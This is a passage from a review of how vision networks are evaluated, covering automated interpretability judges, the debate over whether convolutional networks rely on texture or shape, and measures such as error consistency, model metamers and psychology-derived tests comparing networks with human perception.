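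A group matched to "striped belly" may actually respond to branches if birds with striped bellies usually sit on them in the data. To test for such coincidences, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the group matched to "striped belly" should switch on and the group matched to "plain belly" should switch off. Their TAPAScore measures how consistently this happens.

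The null control was an autoencoder with random weights. Of the measures tested, only the matching score and the TAPAScore reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

Klotz and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but often responded less accurately when a single attribute changed. A large dictionary offers more candidates, so more of them will fit the annotations by chance, and even random autoencoders score higher as they grow. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice conflicts with the Monosemanticity Score, which rises with dictionary size. Both measures could be accurate, because a very large dictionary may contain features that each respond to nearly identical images without corresponding to any attribute people would name.

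Relying on annotations creates the same limitation as in Network Dissection. A feature that cleanly represents something nobody annotated does not raise the score, so a low score may reflect gaps in the list of attributes rather than flaws in the autoencoder.

### When the judge shares the network's blind spots

A model that replaces the human judge may share the errors of the network under study, because the two often learned from the same collections of photographs or belong to the same family. People can also misjudge a network, but they did not learn to see from those photographs. Suppose that CLIP and DINOv2 both treat cows and green fields as nearly the same thing because the two usually appear together. A CLIP feature that responds to fields would have many cows among its top images, DINOv2 would rate these images as very similar, and the feature would get a high score as a clear "cow"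 feature. A model judge can also miss a real pattern. If a feature responds to the blur of a cheap camera, its top images may show completely different objects, and a similarity model that mostly ignores blur would give the feature a low score.

Using several unrelated judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. Changing the image is safer because it tests the explanation against the network's own response. For example, a picture of a cow on a beach would show whether a supposed cow feature also needs a field to activate, regardless of how DINOv2 represents the picture.

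A judge may also succeed without using the explanation, as the simulated observer can by elimination. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models asked to predict a text classifier's answers did nearly as well without explanations, probably because they solved the classification task themselves. A vision version of that test would need a comparison without explanations, as the human experiments do.

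Human data are also still needed to decide where an automatic judge can be trusted. The Machine Interpretability Score has been compared with people only on units from a few networks that classify ordinary photographs. Someone who wants to use it on chest X-rays would first have to test a sample of units with radiologists, because the human similarity judgments used to train DreamSim were not about X-rays.

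## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by their texture?

The claim that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape comes from a 2018 experiment that many researchers accepted and built on. Other researchers have since tested the claim, and their answers differ partly because they measured different things.

Before 2018, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. But networks could still classify images after scrambling had destroyed the objects' shapes, and they were bad at recognising sketches. BagNets, which only add up evidence from small patches, also classified ImageNet photographs surprisingly well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or on texture.

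### A cat with an elephant's skin

The experimenters first tested people and networks on images with little or no texture. People recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much better than the networks did, but the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they may have made errors because the images were unfamiliar. The experimenters therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another.

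The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, the texture pictures usually show skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so their texture pictures show many bottles side by side. The experiment included only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

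A style-transfer program then repainted the objects with the textures. It produced five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 images in which both categories were the same.

Ten people classified these images. In each trial, they saw a fixation square, then the image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), then a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons, and the experimenters told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the experimenters mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

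The result is a single number:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that name the shape's category and n_texture the number that name the texture's. Other answers don't count. If a network names the shape in 15 of 100 images, the texture in 45 and something else in 40, its shape bias is 15/60, or 25%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
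| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When an image combined the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, people usually answered "cat" and the networks usually answered "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues found a similar bias towards texture in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on a different collection of photographs. When they asked ten other people to ignore the shape and name the texture, the answers still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

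### Training on repainted photographs

If networks use texture because it predicts the class in ordinary photographs, training them on images where it doesn't should change their behaviour. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one method.

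They also checked that the repainting had removed useful local information. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of the repainted ones.

This is strong evidence that the training images affect the bias. Both networks have the same architecture, so it also shows that convolution doesn't make a texture bias inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, although people often repeat the texture-bias claim as if it described how convolutional networks inherently work.

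The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's subtitle that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The table compares four ways of training a ResNet-50. The shape biases in the last two rows are later measurements from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
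|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 23% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias did no better than the ordinary one on any of the three other measures. (It did better on noisy and low-contrast images but worse on blurred ones.) The most accurate network had almost the same shape bias as the ordinary one. So shape bias can't explain why training on both kinds of image helps.

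### Problems with the images and icons

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise style transfer for painting the texture over the background as well as the object. The texture therefore covers more of the image than the object does, so a network that adds up local evidence across the image will find more evidence for the texture's class.

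In a 2018 control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of the texture pictures and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, so the background probably accounts for some of the original result, though the sharp outlines created by cutting out the silhouettes may also have weakened the bias. They found the control hard to interpret because a silhouette filled with bottles doesn't clearly separate shape from texture.

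The same problem affects the main images. A texture made of bottles contains small bottle shapes, and textures also include colour. When a network labels an image "bottle", it may be responding to a small outline of a bottle.

Kim and colleagues found signs of such leakage in the networks' accuracy on different classes. Accuracy at naming the shape in cue-conflict images was related to accuracy on line drawings of edges, but not to accuracy on silhouettes, so the "shape" in these images seems to consist mainly of local contours. Accuracy at naming the texture was also related to accuracy on the shape-only images, which suggests that the texture contained some shape information.

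Many of the images are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and texture categories in cue-conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42% of the time. People in the 2018 study had recognised almost all the original texture pictures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from failing to recognise the texture in the cue-conflict images.

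Burgert and colleagues also object to the response icons, which show outlines of objects and may have nudged unsure participants towards the shape. Their own experiment used written names instead, but it didn't include cue-conflict images, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered. The objection applies only to the human results, because the networks didn't see the icons.

### Problems with the score

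Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as if it named the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

The shape-bias score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. This matters for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make them harder to classify. In the most extreme case that Kim and colleagues tested, adversarial training raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 74%. Yet the adversarially trained network was worse than the ordinary one at recognising shapes, scoring 0.43 against 0.56 on their own test, which I describe below.

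Another objection is that the analysis only counts answers from a restricted list. Suppose a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the list contains cats and dogs but no rabbits, the analysis records "cat", even though the network's top answer was "rabbit". With the restricted list, convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all 1,000 classes allowed, these figures fell to 4% and 21%, so the networks' top answer was usually neither the shape nor the texture.

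However, the restriction hardly affects the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50, which is about 22% with the short list and 18% or 19% with the full one. The objection shows that these images are a poor test of recognition, but the preference for texture remains.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used ordinary photographs instead of images with conflicting cues. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. This tests reliance, meaning how much an observer needs a cue when all the cues agree.

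They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

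Twenty people and 12 networks classified the images. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise an altered image by remembering the original. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
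| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling the pieces leaves the surface pattern inside each piece intact, so a network that relied only on texture should classify shuffled images well and smoothed ones badly. The standard ResNet-50 did the opposite. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict result may have reflected this.

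Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied changes to the training images, more than doubled the share of accuracy that the ResNet-50 kept without local shape. The architecture stayed the same, so standard training must cause much of the weakness. It doesn't cause all of it, since some other convolutional networks with modern training still did badly on this test. The CLIP transformer's results were closest to people's, although people and networks can have similar accuracy and still make different errors.

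### How far the suppression results go

The four alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured the effects of similar settings on 800 ImageNet photographs. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the original texture, according to their measures of fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the original shape. The experiment therefore removes much more shape than texture, and part of the gap between 80% and 28% must come from this difference. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods weaken cues without eliminating them.

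Comparing two observers on the same alteration is safer. Smoothing reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%. On this measure, the network still relies on texture more than people do, which fits the 2018 contrast better than the newer paper's title suggests.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges onto unshuffled photographs. These are the scores for the standard ResNet-50:

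| Grid | Edges only | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The edges alone impair recognition a lot on the finest grid, but shuffling impairs it much more. The copied lines also interrupt some real contours, so even the middle column reflects a small loss of shape.

The choice of photographs raises another doubt. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the images that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. Such images may contain several strong cues, so a network could answer correctly even with one removed. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 80% and 28%, because choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 16. But they suggest that texture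 matters more than the results from the selected photographs indicate.

The order stayed the same, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Local shape mattered unusually little for some classes, including corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count a region as texture if its statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles is a texture. Burgert and colleagues use the word for fine, repetitive surface detail, and they count an ear or a bottle neck that takes up a small part of an image as local shape. Many copies of that ear or bottle neck could form a texture in the 2018 experiment. Both papers could therefore be describing networks that use small, local patterns and make little use of the object as a whole.

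### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so the experimenters rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

Here A_altered and A_original are the accuracies on the altered and original images, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. If a network scores 80% on the original images and 50% on the altered ones, and guessing would score 20%, its relative accuracy is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5.

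Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical image collections. Colour is informative in photographs of skin and stained tissue, for example. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. Weakening texture reduced performance moderately for tissue and blood cells but only a little for skin and retinas.

For satellite and aerial images, weakening texture greatly reduced performance on all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Shuffling had less effect than it did on ordinary photographs. This makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, which have no fixed outline.

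These comparisons also have weaknesses. Burgert and colleagues checked the strength of their filter on ImageNet photographs, but the same filter may remove much more from an aerial photograph, where a house only a few pixels wide could lose its shape along with its texture. Two of the medical networks had learned little, with average per-class accuracies of 44% for retinas and 54% for skin, so their profiles are weak evidence of how a good medical network works.

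Training history matters too. Networks for satellite images that were pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance when the experimenters removed texture or colour. A claim about "convolutional networks" based only on photographs of everyday objects doesn't apply to every use of them.

### The same patches, two objects

Shuffling shows what a network loses when an object's parts are in the wrong arrangement, but not whether the network can recognise an object by that arrangement. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. For instance, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

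A diffusion model generated the pairs. This kind of model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time, guided by a text description. At each step, the model predicted what noise to remove for a picture of a wolf. The program then rearranged the patches, and the model predicted what noise to remove for a picture of an elephant. The program combined the two predictions at every step, which produced patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

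The images cover nine categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, and the share of such pairs is its configural shape score. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that answers "wolf" for both images gets no credit, even if one of them is a wolf. Getting worse at recognising textures can raise a network's shape bias, but it can't raise this score.

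Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. A vision transformer trained with class labels and a SigLIP transformer, which learned from images with text, had similar ImageNet accuracies (76% and 75%), but their configural shape scores were 24% and 78%. A ResNet-50 scored 17% for configural shape. The published scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 pairs. If so, the two transformers solved 17 and 56 of them, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

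Training on stylised images greatly increases shape bias, but it hardly changed the configural shape score. Adversarial training didn't raise the score much either. Both methods therefore shift a network's answers away from texture without making the network much more sensitive to how parts fit together.

A network might pass the test using only the borders where two patches meet, since these differ between the two arrangements. BagNets can detect these borders but can't relate distant parts of the image. They scored only 1% to 6%, so local borders are not enough, at least for BagNets.

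Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information inside the transformers. DINOv2's configural shape score dropped sharply when each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. The score hardly changed when they blocked nearby patches and allowed only distant ones. Restricting exchange to nearby patches had less effect on the label-trained transformer, which had a low score to begin with.

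The test images look like black paint on a grey background, and networks trained on large web collections have probably seen more paintings than networks trained on ImageNet. This could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because training on photographs repainted as art barely helped. Doshi and colleagues also note that the diffusion model can produce only some of the possible arrangements, and that the test covers whole objects, not how their parts are built.

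### Shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built new shape and texture cues for a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. They collected 300 photographs of each.

For the shape images, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from the object's interior, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People correctly identified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

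The score allows all of a network's classes as answers and gives partial credit for near misses:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking for image i. If "hourglass" comes first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Kim and colleagues report shape and texture sensitivity separately, and also calculate a preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two.

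| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% |

The BagNet is a control. It can't detect large shapes, so its shape sensitivity should be close to zero, and it is. The ResNet-50 recognised both cues about equally well. The ResNet-152 did better with shape, but still usually classified images by texture when the two conflicted.

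Earlier studies disagreed about which cue makes networks accurate, and separate scores for shape and texture also help answer this question. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks had a lower shape bias on cue-conflict images when only the training of a ResNet-50 varied, but a higher shape bias when the architecture varied. When the training varied, the separate scores showed that accuracy rose with sensitivity to both cues.

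REFINED-BIAS presents shape and texture cues in separate images of different categories, so its "preference" score doesn't measure which cue a network favours when the two compete. A score of 0.5 means only that the network recognises the ten shapes as well as the ten textures, and using easier textures would change the score. Kim and colleagues found that with less distinctive categories, the effects of shape-focused training on preference were no longer statistically significant.

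They also validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected. They assumed that certain kinds of training, such as on stylised images, should raise shape preference, and their benchmark showed this while the others didn't. But stylised training had only a weak effect on the configural shape score, which suggests that the assumption could be wrong. Some comparisons also used only three networks, and the test of stylised training left out the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias.

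Kim and colleagues fairly criticise the suppression experiment for not fully accounting for fine texture. Their criticism that it relies on a ratio is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues divide a network's accuracy by its own accuracy on normal images, so getting worse at one cue doesn't automatically raise the score for another. Kim and colleagues also describe the patch experiment as a test of global shape only, which is accurate but was also its purpose. They didn't run it on the same networks because its code was not public.

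### Preference, reliance and ability

These experiments measure three properties that are not necessarily correlated. Preference is which cue decides the answer when two cues conflict. Reliance is how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing. Ability is how well a network can recognise objects from one cue alone.

Suppose a network can recognise a zebra from either its stripes or its outline. It labels a striped horse "zebra", so it prefers texture to shape when the two conflict. It also labels a zebra correctly after the stripes have been blurred away, so it doesn't rely on texture. Someone who saw only the result for the striped horse would wrongly predict that the network needs stripes.

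The best-supported claim is that convolutional networks favour texture over shape when the two conflict. When style transfer combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually name the texture's class, while people usually name the shape's. The background and the leaking cues make the size of the effect uncertain, but critics also found the effect when they took their own measurements on the same images.

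The claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture overstates how much they rely on it. A standard ResNet-50 loses much more accuracy when shuffling breaks up local shape than when texture is altered, although the alterations differ in strength, so the exact balance between its reliance on shape and on texture is uncertain. It does rely on texture more than people do. The ResNet-50 is also able to use shape, since it recognises contour drawings about as well as patches of texture. Its main weakness is recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts. The label-trained transformer is not much better at this, so convolution can't be the only cause.

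## What does agreement with human perception show about how a network works?

A network that named the shape in every cue-conflict image, as people nearly always do, could still recognise objects very differently from a person. The claim that a network recognises objects as people do is a general claim about its mechanism. If the claim were true, users could predict the network's mistakes from their own. Researchers test it by giving people and networks the same images and measuring how well their behaviour matches.

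### Accuracy as the image gets worse

A person and a network can both classify 95% of clean photographs correctly and still differ greatly on blurred ones. Psychophysicists therefore degrade images in small steps and plot accuracy at each step to show where each starts to fail. In an invented example, the person's accuracy stays at 95% under light blur and drops to 80% under heavy blur, while the network's drops to 60% and then 20%.

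In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) drew such curves for five convolutional networks. For each class, they took the image that the network classified most confidently and applied up to 200 levels of blur, noise, occlusion, or changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness. They also rotated and resized computer-drawn objects. In one task, the network had to match an altered image to one of two others, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Shrinking an object to 20% of its original size left its structure clearly visible, but every network's accuracy fell to about 60% or lower.

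The five networks had similar curves, which RichardWebster and colleagues attribute to the networks being trained on the same images. People's accuracy was close to the networks' in only two of 11 experiments. People were more accurate in most of the others, but the networks were more accurate at low contrast and at high brightness.

The human data are limited. The 24 participants did only five trials per alteration, all at one strength, while the study tested the networks at a range of strengths. In the classification task, people chose from three classes and the networks from 1,000, which explains part of the human advantage there.

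### Do two observers fail on the same images?

Even identical curves would not show that a person and a network fail on the same photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency. Two observers agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Accurate observers agree often by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

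expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both are right on 68 images and both are wrong on 8, the observed agreement is 0.76 and κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.25. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

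Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and one copies some of the other's responses and answers independently the rest of the time. κ is the share of responses it would have to copy to produce the observed agreement. In the example, the network behaves as if it copied a quarter of the person's successes and failures.

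The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

A high κ can't prove that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that always return the same list but use different steps. A low κ is evidence against a shared strategy, but it has to be judged against the κ between two people, because people also make random slips. On cue-conflict images, the average κ between two people was 0.331.

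The 2020 study compared this figure with the results for CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers called it the best current model of the brain regions that recognise objects. Its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The κ between CORnet-S and the ResNet-50 was 0.711. The brain-inspired design did not make the network's errors more like people's on these images.

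### Unequal accuracy limits the score

Error consistency corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on accuracy. If a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a network on 20, they can agree on at most 40 images, 20 that both get right and 20 that both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.32, so κ can't exceed (0.40 − 0.32)/0.68, or about 0.12, even if the network fails on every image that the person gets wrong.

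This affects the cue-conflict results, where the shape counts as the correct answer. The κ of 0.07 is therefore low partly because convolutional networks seldom name the shape, as measurements of their shape bias had already shown.

The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded trials and recalculating κ. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks in the best-known benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

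### From the 2021 benchmark to current models

That benchmark, model-vs-human, comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). It contains 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or false colours. In a laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds and choosing from 16 categories. The study compared their answers with those of 52 networks.

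The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the image sets, but people's errors still agreed much more with other people's than with any network's. Most networks made errors on the same images as other networks, even those with very different designs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar photographs learn the same shortcuts.

On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, where people were still more accurate than the networks, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Some of that relationship may come from how error consistency (κ) is calculated, since the upper limit on κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches people's.

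When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to these results, the gap between people and networks remained, but every network's interval overlapped with those of the networks ranked next to it. A ranking by error consistency therefore can't show which of two closely ranked networks is more human-like.

By 2023, the highest published score belonged to Imagen, a text-to-image model that researchers had adapted to classify images. Some took this as a sign that learning to generate images makes a model's vision more like human vision. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noted that Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. To test whether this step could explain Imagen's score, they removed fine detail from the images given to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP that doesn't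 generate images.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to maximise the score | 0.38 | 73% |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's score above Imagen's. The evidence about Imagen is indirect, because the experiments add the shrinking step to other networks and do not remove it from Imagen. But Imagen's score no longer gives much reason to think that generating images is what makes a network agree with human perception. The fitted filter's 0.38 is probably slightly too high, since Wolff and colleagues fitted and tested the filter on the same images.

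Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which raises the maximum possible κ. This can't fully explain the higher score, because Imagen was about as accurate and scored only 0.31. Wolff and colleagues suggest that blur imitates human vision. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing remove fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. A filter based on earlier measurements of people's sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns scored 0.365, almost as high as the best blur.

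The blur raised OpenCLIP's score by about a third without changing any of the network's weights. Some of the gap between people and networks must therefore come from differences in the information they receive rather than in how they process it.

Results from newer tests are mixed. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 on a new set of altered images and concludes that people and networks still differ considerably. But the experiment collected only one human response per image, so it can't measure how often two people would agree on the same image.

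Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including closed commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One task used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 texture study and the recorded answers of that study's ten participants. 34 models were more accurate than the participants, but only four of them reached the average κ between two participants, 0.489, and all four were closed models. The models' highest κ scores, between 0.54 and 0.59, are within the range of individual participants, whose κ with the rest of the group went up to 0.616.

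This shows that a model can be more accurate than people and still have trouble with the same images. But 80 images are far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the test can't reliably separate these four models from those just below them. The models also did three other tasks, which were picking the odd colour out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that resembles people on silhouettes may not resemble them on colours. Athreya and Malladi themselves say that agreement with people doesn't imply human-like internal mechanisms.

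### Images on which rival models disagree

If two models both label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, those photographs can't show which model is more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore created images that make models disagree. An optimisation program adjusts the pixels until, for example, one model confidently classifies the image as a 3 and another confidently classifies it as a 7. People then judge how likely each digit is to be present. If they see a 7, the first model has clearly failed to predict human perception.

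The experimenters compared the models on handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. They didn't need to know the correct answers in advance, because they used people's judgements to decide between the models. The models that best predicted those judgements had learned what images of each class look like, and not only how to tell the classes apart. None of the models fully explained the human responses.

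The ranking in the 2020 study is consistent with the idea that generative learning makes models more human-like, which Wolff and colleagues questioned. But the models differed in more than one way, so the ranking alone can't show which difference mattered. Controversial images can refute a model, but the top-ranked model is only the best of those tested. The two results are compatible, since one concerns Imagen's score on altered photographs and the other concerns small models on synthetic images.

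### Images that a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences between inputs that don't affect a network's response. They borrowed the idea from colour vision, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical to people.

Suppose a toy layer has a single unit that adds two pixels. The images (3, 5) and (7, 1) both give 8, so the layers above can't distinguish them. To find a similar pair for a real network, experimenters choose a photograph and a layer, then start from noise and adjust the pixels until the layer's activations closely match those for the photograph. The network then gives nearly the same output for both images. If the network ignores the same differences as people, people should recognise the synthetic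 image too.

Metamers are images that a network treats as equivalent to an ordinary photograph, but those from the late layers of many networks were completely unrecognisable to people. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though people still recognised them less well than the network did. Other networks also often failed to recognise the metamers that people found hard, so some of each network's insensitivities seem to be particular to that network rather than required by the task.

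Metamers can expose a difference that error consistency misses, because no collection of photographs is likely to include such images. They are also very different from the network's training images, so the network's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it recognises ordinary photographs. Disagreement on metamers therefore needn't undermine the claim that the network acts like a person on photographs, but it does count against the stronger claim that the two compute the same thing, which implies that they should also agree on unusual images.

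### Experiments from the psychology laboratory

Psychologists have spent more than a century designing images that each isolate one aspect of vision. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) turned 30 of the psychologists' experiments into image sets for testing networks, and ran 15 networks on nine of the sets.

For objects that the network can name, the researchers measured its accuracy on altered images. For unfamiliar shapes, they compared its activations. For example, people see a partly hidden disc as complete, but see a disc with a notch cut out as notched. If a network does the same, its activations for a full disc should be closer to those for the partly hidden disc than to those for the notched one.

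To test whether a network is subject to illusions, researchers trained a small additional network, called a decoder, to read a quantity such as the length of a line from the main network's activations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the fins at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. The researchers trained the decoder on images with the lines and fins scrambled, where there is no illusion. If the main network is subject to the illusion, the decoder should then overestimate the length of lines with outward fins.

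| Experiment | What people do | Did the networks do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden shapes | Treat them as complete | Yes |
| Changes in basic shape properties | Notice a change from straight to curved more than a change in the amount of curvature | Yes |
| Changes in the position of parts | Notice changes in how parts relate more than other shifts | No |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | See the line with outward fins as longer | Mostly no |
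| Ebbinghaus illusion | See a circle as larger when smaller circles surround it | Mixed |
| Jastrow illusion | See the lower of two identical arcs as longer | Mostly yes, but some estimates were ten times the real size |
| Three sets of altered images, such as dotted drawings | Recognise over 90% | No, accuracy was much lower |

These results may even overstate the networks' similarity to people, because for the experiments on similarity and illusions Biscione and colleagues report the layer with the largest effect in each network. Results often varied between layers, and some of the similarities to people did not hold in more detailed analyses. Negative results can also be inconclusive, since a decoder that learned from scrambled figures may fail on intact ones for reasons unrelated to the illusion.

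Biscione and colleagues did not collect new human data, so their tests can show whether an effect goes in the same direction as in humans, but not whether it is the same size. They consider this acceptable because the human effects are large and well established. They also worry that a fixed set of human responses would give researchers another target to optimise for.

### Prediction or controlled experiments?

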